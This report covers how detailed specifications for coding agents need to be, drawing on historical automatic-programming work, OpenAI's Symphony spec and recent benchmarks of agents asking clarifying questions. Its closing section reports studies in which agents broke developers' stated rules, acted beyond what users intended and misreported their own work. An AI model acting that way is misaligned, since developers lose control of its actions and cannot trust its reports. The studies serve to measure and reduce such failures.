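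Brooks gave a broader explanation of why deciding what to build would stay hard. He divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, which belong to the problem, and accidental ones, which come from the tools of the day. High-level languages had removed accidental difficulties such as managing registers. Brooks believed that most of the remaining difficulty was essential and lay in working out a precise and very detailed set of interlocking concepts and testing whether they were right.

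This limits what any tool can achieve by making code easier to write. If accidental work takes up a share a of the total effort, removing all of it multiplies productivity by at most 1/(1 − a). A tenfold gain would require a to be at least 0.9, and if a is 0.5, productivity can only double. Grove estimated that code is 10 to 20 percent of an engineer's value, not of their hours. If writing code also took that share of the effort, eliminating that work would raise productivity by only 11 to 25 percent.

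Brooks had no measurements of a, and his formula treats the two kinds of work as separate when they aren't. He thought clients couldn't specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it, so he recommended building quick prototypes. Prototypes are easier to build when code is easier to write, so a tool that only removes accidental work can also help people discover what they want. This may be the strongest reason to expect more from coding agents than Brooks's formula allows.

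Brooks also noted that programming from a bare statement of the problem had already worked in programs that generate sorting routines and in some systems for solving differential equations. A few parameters describe each of those problems, many solution methods are known, and explicit rules determine which method to use. He could not see how to extend this approach to ordinary software.

### Requirements that nobody can complete

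Rich and Waters spent years on the Programmer's Apprentice, a project to build an assistant for programmers. They discuss what they call the cocktail party description of automatic programming, in which someone who knows nothing about programming writes a brief requirement and a system that knows only about programming turns it into an efficient program. They find six myths in this description. The most important one for this report is the myth that requirements can be complete.

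Their example is a cash machine. The basic steps are easy to describe: the customer inserts a card, enters a password, chooses an account and an amount, and receives the money. But this description leaves out what each screen looks like, what the machine compares the password with, and how the bank protects stored passwords from its own staff. A complete requirement would also list every possible error by the customer, the machine, the bank's computer or the communication lines, and how to handle each. The client also wants code that is easy to modify, delivered soon and at a reasonable price. These wishes conflict, and nobody can state in advance exactly how to trade them off.

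Rich and Waters argue that even contracts, which people often cite to defend complete requirements, depend on both sides making an effort in good faith. A party who wants to cheat can always do so without violating the contract's literal terms. In their view, an automatic programming system should likewise make reasonable assumptions about whatever the client leaves out, and not do the minimum that the written requirements call for.

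A complete requirement would permit only programs that its author would accept, which is one of our two conditions for reliable control. Rich and Waters say that no real requirement can do this. They rely on good faith instead, so part of the result depends on how the system usually behaves rather than on the text.

Another myth is that programming is a serial process, in which a user writes a requirement and the system then builds the program. Rich and Waters expected a continuing dialogue, in which the system would explain its assumptions so that users could correct them. They also denied that programming would disappear. Spreadsheets had let people get results without a programmer, but maintaining a complicated spreadsheet was much like maintaining a program.

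### What the listener has to know

Rich and Waters observe that nobody can describe something briefly unless the listener knows at least as much about the subject as the speaker. They trace a request for accounting software from a manager to an accounting expert, then to a systems analyst, then to a programmer. Accounting knowledge matters most near the start of this chain and programming knowledge near the end. Someone who knows nothing about programming never talks directly to someone who knows nothing about accounting.

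David Barstow had met this problem at Schlumberger, an oil services company. His 1984 paper *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* examined the company's programs for interpreting oil well logs, the measurements that instruments record as they rise through a borehole. The programs ran from 50 to 200 pages of Fortran. In a typical one, only about a quarter of the calculating code applied the geological model. The rest handled special situations, such as a result in which water filled more than 100% of the space in the rock. A short description of such a program would probably cover the geological model and leave out the special situations.

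Barstow's group built a program generator called φ0. An analyst entered a model as a set of equations, using menus and the field's ordinary notation. One example had four equations and six unknowns, two of which the instruments measured. φ0 solved one equation for one term, substituted the result into the others, and repeated this until it had a list of assignments to write out in Lisp or Fortran. Analysts normally spent hours or days on test programs like these, so a generator that took seconds or minutes looked useful.

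But φ0 was never widely used. It accepted only equations, while analysts also think in sequences of steps and in conditions. Barstow concluded that a specialized generator needs either a broad scope or a convenient way to mix its output with handwritten code.

The group then worked through harder cases on paper. One problem had seven equations in seven unknowns, which algebra could have solved directly. But two of the equations are only rough approximations, so a log analyst would instead use the more reliable measurements to work out the solid part of the rock and deal with the fluids separately. The specification was mathematically complete, but it omitted the fact that some of its equations were less reliable.

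### Specifications that run

Some researchers tried to avoid writing a separate implementation by making specifications executable. Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones objected to this in 1989. Fuchs (1992) summarizes their case in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable* before answering it. They argued that executable languages are less expressive, that proving a general property is more powerful than running test cases, and that it is easier to verify an implementation against a more abstract specification. They also warned that an executable specification may give one particular result where an abstract one allows several. Programmers may then copy that accidental choice, believing it was intended.

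Fuchs answered Hayes and Jones by making their examples run. They specify sorting by requiring the result to contain the same items as the input and to be in order. Fuchs writes almost the same two conditions in a logic language, and the computer searches for a list that satisfies both by trying one arrangement after another. This works only on short lists. Ten different numbers have about 3.6 million arrangements, and trying every arrangement of 20 different numbers would take 77 years at a billion per second.

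The specification for the greatest common divisor of two numbers requires that the answer divides both and that no larger number does. A computer that took this literally could search forever for a larger one. Fuchs therefore adds an upper limit, since no divisor of a positive number can exceed the number itself. The addition is very small, but it concerns how to find the answer, and a person had to supply it.

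Fuchs shows that expressiveness is a weaker objection than Hayes and Jones thought, at least for small problems. By 2009, *agile specifications* suggested that two decades of advances might have made executing specifications feasible more generally. The objection about test cases still stands, because running a specification shows only what happens in the cases someone tries. But Fuchs was more worried that the specification might be wrong. A client who cannot read logic can watch a program run and say it isn't what they wanted. Someone still has to write the logic first, and Fuchs reserves the word "specification" for texts in a formal language.

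### Why few projects used formal methods

In formal methods, a person writes a formal specification, a programmer writes ordinary code, and a machine checks a proof that the code satisfies the specification. Wayne notes that even most developers of high-assurance software, such as the software in medical devices and aircraft, don't work this way.

One reason is that the right specification is hard to find. Suppose we define a sorted list as one in which no item is smaller than the one before it, and ask for a proof that a function always returns a sorted list. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list would pass. Hayes and Jones rule this out in their sorting example by requiring the output to have the same items as the input, but somebody had to think of that requirement. Other requirements are much harder to formalize. Wayne gives the example of software that must tell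 parks from birds. We can explain the difference to a person with pictures, but not easily in logic. Brooks made a similar complaint in 1986, that even a perfect proof establishes only that a program meets its specification, and that much of the work is debugging the specification.

Proofs are also hard to write. A proof may rely on a + (b + c) being equal to (a + b) + c, which is true of ordinary numbers. In C++ this can fail, because adding 1 to the largest integer the machine can store has no defined result. In the IronFleet project, Microsoft needed 3.7 person-years to produce 5,000 lines of verified code, or about four lines a day by Wayne's estimate. Models can now write many such proofs, which reduces the work but doesn't show whether the specification is right.

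Finally, most projects could get nearly as much reliability with much less effort. Teams using Cleanroom, a method based on careful documentation and thorough code review, can achieve fewer than one bug per 1,000 lines in production without proofs. Proofs worked best where it was easy to say what people wanted, as with CompCert, whose specification amounts to never mistranslating a program.

Formal specifications could still be useful without a proof that the code is correct. Wayne considers the requirement that a system log all messages. Anyone who tries to formalize it has to decide whether "all messages" includes ones that never arrive, whether a message may appear in the log twice, and what happens if the server fails halfway through. Someone writing the requirement in English might never think of these questions.

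### Model-driven architecture and the edited code

Model-driven architecture, which the Object Management Group (an industry standards body) launched in 2001, used diagrams as the source. "Model" here means a description of a program, not a language model. Developers drew a system's parts and their relationships in a standard notation called UML, without choosing a particular platform. A tool then translated the diagrams into a version for one platform and generated code from that version.

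This saved work on repetitive code, such as database tables and the classes that matched them. But the diagrams seldom covered detailed behavior, so programmers often added it by hand to the generated files. When the design later changed, running the generator again could overwrite these edits, while changing only the code meant that the diagrams no longer described the program. Some tools marked regions of the code that the generator would not overwrite. Others tried to copy code changes back into the diagrams, which worked only for changes the diagrams could express.

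In 1977, Balzer and colleagues put maintenance at about 70 percent of the lifetime cost of a large system. They proposed that people change the informal specification and let the computer produce the formal one again. This is close to the spec-as-source practice described in the last section. It depends on a description detailed enough that nobody needs to edit the output. The Simulink models that car engineers use are detailed enough, but UML diagrams usually weren't.

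### Old obstacles and coding agents

| Attempt | Who can read the input | Is its meaning fixed? | Who fills the gaps | What checks the output | What happens on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBOL and other compiled languages | Programmers, and others in part | Mostly | The programmer | The compiler, then tests | People edit the source and compile again |
| Balzer's prototype | People who know the field, before the researchers add parentheses | No | Rules that use context, then the user | Rules for sensible programs, then the user | People edit the text and run the system again (proposed) |
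| Barstow's φ0 | Log analysts | Yes | The analyst | Trials on real data | The analyst edits the equations |
| Executable specifications | People trained in logic | Yes | The author | Trial runs | People edit the specification and run it again |
| Formal verification | Specialists | Yes | The author, then the programmer | A machine-checked proof | People revise the code and often the proof |
| Model-driven architecture | Developers who know UML | In part | Programmers, in the generated code | Tests | People regenerate and may lose edits, or let the model go out of date |
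| Coding agents | Almost anyone | No | The language model, often without asking | Tests, often the agent's own, and reviewers | People edit the prose or the code, and a new run may fill the gaps differently |

Language models have removed one obstacle, the need for formal input. In 1992 Rich and Waters thought that conversation in natural language was far beyond the abilities of artificial intelligence, and automatic programming researchers hardly studied it. A coding agent now accepts the sentences that Balzer's group had to mark up by hand.

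Models have also reduced the shortage of domain knowledge. Rich and Waters saw no hint that a machine could become an expert in every field, but a current model contains a great deal of knowledge about accounting and some about geology. It might well be able to identify which of Barstow's equations deserve less trust, but it is much less likely to contain the exceptions a particular company has promised its customers.

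The objection that requirements cannot be complete applies to prose as much as to logic, so a model's fluency doesn't resolve it. We need evidence on whether the assumptions a model makes to fill the gaps are reasonable often enough, and whether people notice the unreasonable ones. Dijkstra's claim about total effort is also unresolved, because the time people save writing code may go into checking it. We also can't assume that a team can regenerate a large program from its specification without losing decisions that exist only in the code.

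Balzer's prototype recorded its assumptions and prompted the user when it could not resolve an ambiguity. A developer can tell a coding agent to do the same, but the basic loop doesn't require it, and the agent may not detect that a sentence has a second reading.

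## Deciding how much the specification has to say

Rich and Waters argued that no requirement can be complete, so the writer of a specification has to decide where to stop. Gabriella Gonzalez, who writes the programming blog *Haskell for all*, argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that a specification precise enough to reliably produce a working program has to become code or something very like it.

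Gonzalez's example is Symphony, which OpenAI released in 2026 as a specification for other people to build from. Symphony watches a team's task board, starts a coding agent on each open task, and restarts the agent if it fails. The specification is a Markdown file, but much of it reads like a program. It lists 14 fields for tracking a running agent and gives nearly all of them a data type. It also has formulas for the number of free slots and the delay before a retry, and whole procedures in pseudocode, which looks like code but isn't in a real programming language. The file is already a sixth the size of the version OpenAI published with it in the programming language Elixir.

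Even so, the specification didn't reliably produce a working program. Gonzalez followed OpenAI's suggestion and asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, which Claude fixed when prompted. After that the program ran without error messages, but the agent it started made no progress on the sample task of creating an empty code repository.

Gonzalez also doubts that writing specifications makes people think harder. Gonzalez thinks parts of Symphony's text look machine-written, with many sentences in the style of a specification but no overall purpose. A team that adopts specifications to save time is unlikely to spend that time thinking carefully.

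### OpenAI's account of the same document

OpenAI reports much better results. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) reports that Codex built the Elixir version of Symphony in one attempt, then successfully built it in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI judged success.

*Building Symphony* describes how Symphony's creator wrote the specification. The engineer started from a working program, extracted its useful ideas into prose, asked Codex to build from that prose in different languages, and fixed the gaps that each result exposed. The successful builds are weaker evidence than they seem, because the engineer had used builds in the same languages to correct the specification. Haskell was not one of those languages, so Gonzalez's attempt was a fairer test, although it was only one attempt and used a different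 agent.

That attempt doesn't show whether Symphony's specification permits a program that gets stuck or Claude Code departed from the specification. Gonzalez anticipates the objection that Haskell is an unusual choice, and replies that an agent that struggles with Haskell cannot reliably go beyond its training data. That may be true, but it is a complaint about the agent, and more detail in the specification might not help.

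Gonzalez also gives the example of YAML, a format for configuration files. YAML has an extremely detailed specification and a set of conformance tests, yet most programs that read it don't fully conform. Programmers wrote many of those programs by hand, so a detailed specification doesn't guarantee that people will follow it either.

### The retry rule with the numbers filled in

Symphony has its own version of the retry sentence from the first section. When an agent's run fails, Symphony waits before starting another, and the specification gives the delay in milliseconds:

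delay = min(10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1), cap)

The cap is 300,000 milliseconds (300 seconds) unless a team changes it. On the first retry the exponent is zero, so the delay is 10 seconds. It then doubles to 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds. The sixth delay would be 320 seconds, but "min" returns the smaller of that and the cap, so the sixth and all later delays are 300 seconds.

Suppose our developer replaced "waiting longer each time" with this formula. The table shows which of the seven open choices the formula would settle, and what the rest of Symphony's specification adds in the version Kotliarskyi and colleagues published.

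| Open choice | Formula alone | Rest of Symphony's specification |
|---|---|---|
| Whether five includes the first attempt | Open | Numbers the retries from 1, but the retry section sets no limit |
| First delay | 10 seconds | Uses 1 second if the run ended normally |
| Growth of the delay | Doubles | Same |
| Cap on the delay | 300 seconds | Lets each team change it |
| Random variation | None | Same |
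| Which errors to retry | Open | Any error that ends a run, and runs that stall |
| Payments | Open | No direct equivalent |

The formula settles four of the seven. It doesn't settle whether "five times" includes the first request, because the delays begin 10, 20, 40 either way. If it does, there are four delays totalling 150 seconds, and if it doesn't, there are five totalling 310. The formula rules out random variation, but a reader can't tell whether that was deliberate.

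The closest equivalent to a double payment would be an agent that posts a comment or opens a pull request just before its run fails, then does it again on the next run. Symphony passes the retry number into the agent's prompt so that a team can write different instructions for a retry, but leaves the content of those instructions up to the team.

A long specification can also contradict itself. Section 10.5 of Symphony's specification lets each implementation decide what happens when an agent asks for user input, but later requires the program to fail the run immediately. Under the second rule, the run of an agent that asked a question would fail, and the agent would start again ten seconds later and quite possibly ask it again.

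### A specification permits many programs

*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* replies to the comic strip that Gonzalez's post expands on. It points out that a specification corresponds to a set of possible programs and code is one of them, so the two are different whenever the set contains more than one program.

In the essay, a specification is sufficient when every reasonable, good-faith implementation would satisfy the person who wrote it. For example, a businessperson asks in a single sentence for a tool to convert miles to kilometers. The request leaves almost everything open, including whether the tool is a phone app or a web page and whether it multiplies by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. For 100 miles, those factors give 160, 161 and 160.9 kilometers. If the businessperson would be happy with any of these tools, the sentence is enough. A converter that also secretly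 mines cryptocurrency wouldn't count as good faith.

This is close to our own standard, that the text should permit only programs its author would accept. It also shows that the title of Gonzalez's post is wrong if taken literally. Symphony's specification permits programs in at least six languages, so it isn't the same thing as any of those programs. But the reply is less effective against the practical complaint about effort, because a text can permit many programs and still be as tedious to write as code.

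In *Using Formal Methods at Work*, Wayne recommends formal specifications that can be orders of magnitude smaller than the code. One of them reduces a whole error-handling subsystem to a choice between "do the good thing" and "do the error thing". A machine can use this to check whether the overall design handles every mixture of good and bad messages. It would be a poor specification for a coding agent, which would have to invent what each of the two things involves. Wayne's specifications can be short because people use them to examine a design, and somebody still writes the program.

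A property can also be much shorter than the code that achieves it. "No customer pays twice for one order" is seven words, but the code to guarantee it across unreliable networks may take hundreds of lines. When users of the programmers' forum Lobsters discussed Gonzalez's post, one commenter made this general point. Another objected that checking such a property may be no easier than writing the code, which can be true even if the property is easy to state.

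### What the reader would assume anyway

A specification can be much shorter than the program because it has to supply only what its reader would not assume. "Sort the customers by name" is enough for a model that can already write sorting code, but a reader who had never seen a sorting method would need several more lines.

We can borrow a measure from information theory to make this more exact. It is an idealization, and the sources on specifications don't use it. Suppose a model receives only a bare request for a program, and a share q of the programs it might then write would be acceptable. If the model follows every instruction perfectly, an ideal text with no wasted words has to supply

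−log₂ q bits.

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If half of the programs are acceptable, the text has to supply one bit. If only 1 in 1,024 is acceptable, it has to supply ten bits, because ten such answers can pick out one possibility among 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The formula doesn't include the program's length.

The measure supports the advocates of specifications when the software is conventional. Many versions of a to-do list would satisfy the person who asked for one, so q is large and a one-sentence specification may be enough. The measure supports Gonzalez when the rules are peculiar to one business. A delivery company might have 200 negotiated prices, each a three-digit number that the model has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing. Specifying each price takes about ten bits, so all 200 take about 2,000 bits. The code would contain the same 200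 numbers and a few lines to look them up, so the specification would be nearly as long as the code. Wayne gives a similar example of a program that collects information from ten outside services and combines it. Most of the work is in the exact transformations of the data, which a high-level description leaves out.

Symphony falls somewhere between the two. *Building Symphony* gives the core idea in one line, that every open task should have a running agent, but says this isn't enough to build usable software. Symphony's creator lists several additions that weren't obvious at the start, such as leaving a task alone while other tasks block it, and restarting an agent's conversation after a limited number of turns because the agent can otherwise get stuck on what it has already written. By the measure, additions like these belong in the specification. The specification also contains a summary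 of the settings, described as "intentionally redundant", which an ideal reader wouldn't need but a real agent might find useful.

Writers can't reach the ideal length, mainly because they don't know what the model will assume. In one of the first section's examples, the model had a 35% chance of making all ten choices as the author wanted, so an ideal text needs only about 1.5 bits. But an author who can't tell which choices the model will get wrong has to specify all ten. The ideal length also depends on the model, so a text that is long enough for Codex may be too short for Claude Code.

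### Which sentences are worth writing

The measure also treats every unacceptable program as equally bad. A better guide for a single sentence compares its cost with the damage it prevents. If the model would settle a choice correctly with probability p, a mistake would cost L, and writing and reviewing the sentence costs c, then the sentence is worth including when

(1 − p) × L > c.

Suppose each sentence in the specification takes one minute to write. Without a sentence specifying the first delay, the model picks an unwanted one half the time, but correcting it takes only a minute. The expected saving is half a minute, so the sentence isn't worth writing. Without a rule against retrying payments, the model retries them only one time in twenty, but sorting out the double charges takes two working days, or 960 minutes, so the expected saving is 48 minutes. The payment rule supplies less than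 a tenth of a bit of information, since the model would probably have got it right anyway, but it is still the first sentence to write. These figures are invented, but the payment rule would still save more time than the delay rule even if they changed a lot.

An undated essay published by O'Reilly makes the same trade-off for whole documents. A vague prompt is cheap to write, but somebody then has to review the output, explain what was wrong and review again. A full formal specification is expensive at the start and saves some of that later work. The essay expects the lowest total cost to lie somewhere between the two, at a point that depends on the task:

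- For a small, well-bounded task, it recommends stating the goal, a few examples, what is out of scope and how to tell when the work is done.
- Data transformations and connections between systems deserve more detail, because they are easy to test.
- Exploratory work needs less. The writer should set limits on the result without describing it in advance.
- When several agents pass work to one another, every handover needs an exact contract, because the second agent will treat the first one's misunderstanding as fact.

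The essay's advice fits the inequality, though the essay offers no measurements. A mistake does more damage when other agents build on it, and a sentence takes more work when the author has to guess at something nobody knows yet.

Extra text can also do harm. The O'Reilly essay warns that old plans and half-valid examples compete with the current instructions, and the agent may try to follow all of them. This adds to c, which includes the attention a sentence takes from other sentences.

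### Five ways to write the same rule

Ordinary prose is the best way to give reasons. The reason in "Never retry a payment, because the first one may have gone through" also helps an agent handle a case the author forgot, such as refunds. A formula can't do that. But prose also makes it easy to write "waiting longer each time" without noticing how much it leaves unspecified.

Structured sentences force the writer to be more definite. Writers usually reserve "must" or "shall" for obligations, as in "The client MUST NOT retry a payment." Kiro's acceptance criteria follow another common pattern: GIVEN a payment request that has timed out, WHEN the client handles the timeout, THEN it reports the outcome as unknown and sends nothing. Such a criterion is almost a test, but it covers only the situation it describes.

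Examples are easy to check, but readers can infer the wrong rule from them. Delays of 10, 20 and 40 seconds look like doubling, but they also fit a rule that adds 10 seconds, then 20, then 30, which makes the fourth delay 70 seconds instead of 80. Listing six of Symphony's delays is much more informative than listing three, because the last is 300 seconds instead of 320, which reveals the cap. A good set of examples includes the places where the rule changes.

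An interface contract states what one part of a program must give another, including names, types and units. Suppose one agent writes a function that calculates a delay in milliseconds and another writes the timer that uses it. If the timer reads the number as seconds, a delay of 10,000 milliseconds lasts nearly three hours instead of ten seconds. Each part could pass its own tests, and describing each one separately might not prevent the mistake, so the contract has to specify the unit for both.

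Pseudocode fixes the order of steps, sometimes more strictly than the author intended. Symphony's startup procedure starts watching its settings file for changes before it checks that the settings are valid. The text elsewhere requires the check to come before the main loop starts, but an agent can't tell from the pseudocode whether the check must also come after the watching starts. Hayes and Jones made this complaint about executable specifications in 1989.

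Most specifications will need several of these forms. For the retry sentence, a reasonable combination would be Symphony's formula for the delays, a "must not" sentence for payments that gives the reason, and one example showing that five retries can mean six requests.

### What to build and how to build it

A choice belongs in the specification, however technical it is, if anyone outside the program could notice a different choice and object to it. For example, a customer may never notice how long a program waits between retries, but the company running the overloaded server will. This test is more useful than the advice writers often hear, to describe what the program does and leave out how it does it, because a detail that counts as "how" for one reader can count as "what" for another.

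Symphony's specification marks some choices as "implementation-defined", such as which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. The definition of the C language marks its gaps too. Marking a gap lets the agent choose and shows a reviewer that the gap is deliberate.

OpenAI's team learned to specify less of how its agents should do their work. Early versions of Symphony asked Codex only to implement each task. According to Kotliarskyi and colleagues, that proved too limiting, because Codex could also open several pull requests and respond to reviewers' comments. The team gave Codex more tools and replaced strict steps with objectives. But the engineers still work directly with Codex on problems that are ambiguous or need strong judgment.

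### Forty practices from real projects

*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) investigates what good specifications for coding agents contain. The researchers derived ten qualities, such as being unambiguous, complete and verifiable, from an international standard for software requirements and the documentation of nine spec-driven tools. They then searched GitHub for specifications written for agents. Of 850 candidate projects, 206 remained after they removed duplicates, projects with non-English specifications and those with fewer than ten stars (users' bookmarks). They read through these and kept 114.

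Two researchers scored each project from 0 to 3 on every quality. They took the top-scoring fifth of projects for each quality, labeled 5,675 passages by what the writer was doing, and grouped the labels into 40 practices. Thirty guides and blog posts by practitioners contained no further practices. In interviews, 15 people with experience of spec-driven development rated the practices, and a majority agreed with every one.

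Five practices won agreement from 14 of the 15:

- Use words such as "must" consistently. One interviewee's team avoids "should" because an agent may treat it as optional.
- State what happens in exceptional cases, and what is out of scope.
- State technical and operational limits. A billing system may need stricter accuracy than a web page.
- Use one name for each concept. The confusion over whether Boto3's "attempts" include the first request is the kind of problem this prevents.
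- Describe the technical setting, including the languages and tools the project already uses.

Two other practices are especially useful for deciding when to stop adding detail. One is to mark an unresolved decision with a label such as "NEEDS CLARIFICATION", so that the agent doesn't settle it without telling anyone. The other is to give a requirement a number and the conditions under which it applies. One project required database queries to return within five seconds on networks of up to 500 devices. An agent can test that requirement, but the word "fast" would have left both the time limit and the network size open.

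The framework puts required behavior and any technical details the product must satisfy in the specification, and most design decisions in a separate plan. It also recommends recording the data structures. One interviewee's team had specified only its database, and the agents copied the database's layout into the rest of the program because they had no other structure to follow.

The evidence that these practices improve software is limited. Claudino and colleagues found that bug fixes made up 11.8% of saved changes in projects with scores in the top third, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. The top group's code was also about 15% less complex, but an automatic checker found almost the same density of bugs in both groups. The top group's projects had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom group, so they may just have been better staffed, and the researchers note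 that larger projects may invest more in specifications. The method is also somewhat circular, because the practices come from documents that scored well on a standard's criteria, not from documents that agents followed especially well.

One of the 15 interviewees disagreed repeatedly. When asked about putting numbers in requirements, this person replied that "now the AI figures this out", and gave the lowest possible rating to several practices for keeping documents consistent. If this person is right about a given practice and model, the practice is no longer worth the effort. To test this, Claudino and colleagues propose giving agents the same task with a practice included, weakened or left out, and counting how often each agent asks a question, chooses acceptably or breaks a constraint.

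## Finding what the specification leaves out

A writer can mark a decision "NEEDS CLARIFICATION" only after noticing that it is open. The most dangerous gaps are the ones the writer hasn't noticed, so someone else has to find them, and often the only other reader is the agent.

The retry sentence from the first section can illustrate four kinds of flaw. "Up to five times" is ambiguous because it can mean five requests or six. The sentence also omits any mention of payments. If the developer adds "never retry a payment" but another file still contains "retry every failed request", the specification contradicts itself. Finally, a requirement can be clear and consistent but wrong. A developer who believes that a failed payment request never takes any money might write "retry failed payments up to five times", and an agent that follows this instruction will charge some customers twice.

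A careful reader can find ambiguities and contradictions in the text, but finding an omission requires thinking of something the text doesn't mention. A direct question may also fail to reveal a wrong requirement. If the agent asks whether it should retry payments, this developer will say yes. To find the mistake, the agent would have to ask what happens when a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost.

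### Ask, assume or never notice

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic and write a report, sorts their responses to an incomplete prompt into three groups. The agent asks a question, states an assumption and carries on, or shows no sign of having noticed. Given the retry sentence, a coding agent might ask whether five includes the first request, or say in its closing message that it assumed so. If it just writes the loop, the developer can't tell whether it detected the ambiguity.

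Language models often make choices without telling the user. One practitioner interviewed by Claudino and colleagues said the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". *AssumptionMiner* (2026) examined 180 pieces of code written by language models and found at least two undisclosed assumptions in every task, with an average of 3.8. One login program, for example, stored passwords with MD5, which is too weak for that purpose.

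### Removing facts from a task

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would ask for missing facts. They had a model shorten 500 bug reports from 12 Python projects, which removed details such as error messages. Agents worked from the full report, the short one alone, or the short one with the chance to question a second model, which played a user who had read the full report. The agents rarely asked anything unless the prompt told them to. When the prompt required them to ask, they fixed up to 74% more bugs than with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 then fixed 89% as many bugs as it did with full reports, while Llama 3.1 fixed 54% as many. Those models are now well out of date.

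Some later models asked questions more often. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two facts from tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. On 100 altered bug-fixing tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. With answers, GPT-5.2 solved 91% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, up from 69% without them. Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from its few questions, but it already solved 79% without them. In 35 of the 100 tasks, agents could reliably infer what was missing, so asking less isn't always worse.

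Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording could be more misleading than deleting the detail. An agent may notice that a file name is missing, but the wording "the file" encourages it to pick one. "Waiting longer each time" may have the same effect, because it looks like an instruction about delays, so the agent has less reason to ask how long they should be.

Agents also often ask questions late. In a test on simulated office work, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first question, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through the task. By then an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

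Models have much more trouble finding several gaps in a specification than finding one. For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three facts from each of 419 programming puzzles. The best of six models asked the right question in 30% of the puzzles with one gap. No model found both gaps in more than 8% of the puzzles with two, and models almost never found all three. The puzzles needed an average of about 1.65 questions each, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29, and only 0.24 when it had extra time to reason.

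Some of the resulting errors were not due to missing information. One puzzle describes a stack of 100 cards and asks for a program that adds and removes them. After the researchers deleted a sentence saying the stack would never be empty, a model wrote a program that started with no cards and crashed, even though the remaining text still said there were 100. The deleted sentence was redundant for a careful reader, but it had apparently kept the model from misreading the rest.

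### Current models with a client to question

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could ask a model playing the client any number of questions. It then had to build the software without further help, and passed only if the software passed every test. For two of the nine models, the researchers also measured the pass rate when the agent asked no questions and when it had complete requirements from the start.

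| Model | No questions | With questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the loss for Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine, passing 67% of the tasks when it could ask questions. The figures without questions probably exaggerate the loss, because the tests require a specific way of starting the program and a specific output format. No agent could reliably guess those details, whereas a real client might accept any sensible format.

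Agents sometimes misunderstood the client's answers. In a separate quiz, they incorrectly described 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on the model. They explained another 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements correctly but built software that failed the matching tests.

The original human conversations suggest that an agent that asks all its questions before writing any code might miss some requirements. In conversations where clients added requirements after the initial request, an average of 69% of those requirements came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later.

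### The missing rule that stops nothing

An agent that lacks a goal has trouble continuing, but one that lacks a prohibition can finish the job without any sign of trouble. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured the difference on 48 practical tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder. They combined five models with four harnesses and ran complete, ambiguous and incomplete versions of every task, 20,160 runs in all. These are the results for the complete version and the three with something missing:

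| What the agent received | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| No clear goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Missing background, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Missing rule about what is allowed | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero success rate on tasks with a missing rule is less serious than it looks, because the evaluators enforced a rule that the agents hadn't seen. It is more worrying that the agents so rarely asked questions. Nobody answered questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced the result of that run with the average result for the same model and harness on the complete task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when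 a rule was missing. Since agents succeeded on 76.5% of complete tasks, these gains imply that they asked questions in roughly 30% of runs without a goal and about 4% of those without a rule.

The missing payment rule is a gap of this kind. The agent can write the loop, run it and pass its tests without meeting anything that would prompt a question. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports a similar problem with agents that operate live systems. When instructions are incomplete, they act on the wrong target or go beyond what the user intended. Huang and colleagues advise users to state the permitted operations and data access first, then the goal and the inputs. The harness also affects how often agents ask questions. With NullClaw, they asked in 27% of runs with incomplete or ambiguous instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses.

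### What developers complain about

Experiments that delete facts can't show how often gaps cause trouble in ordinary work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for such trouble in 20,574 recorded sessions from 1,639 code repositories. A model found 29,896 possible episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. The model then sorted the episodes by type and cause, sometimes giving one episode several labels.

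| Type of failure | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% |

Tang and colleagues attributed 15.4% of all episodes to an underspecified instruction. Such instructions accounted for 44% of the cases in which the agent misread the developer's intent, or about 12% of all episodes. In one case, the developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, but the agent built a list that loads more items as the user scrolls.

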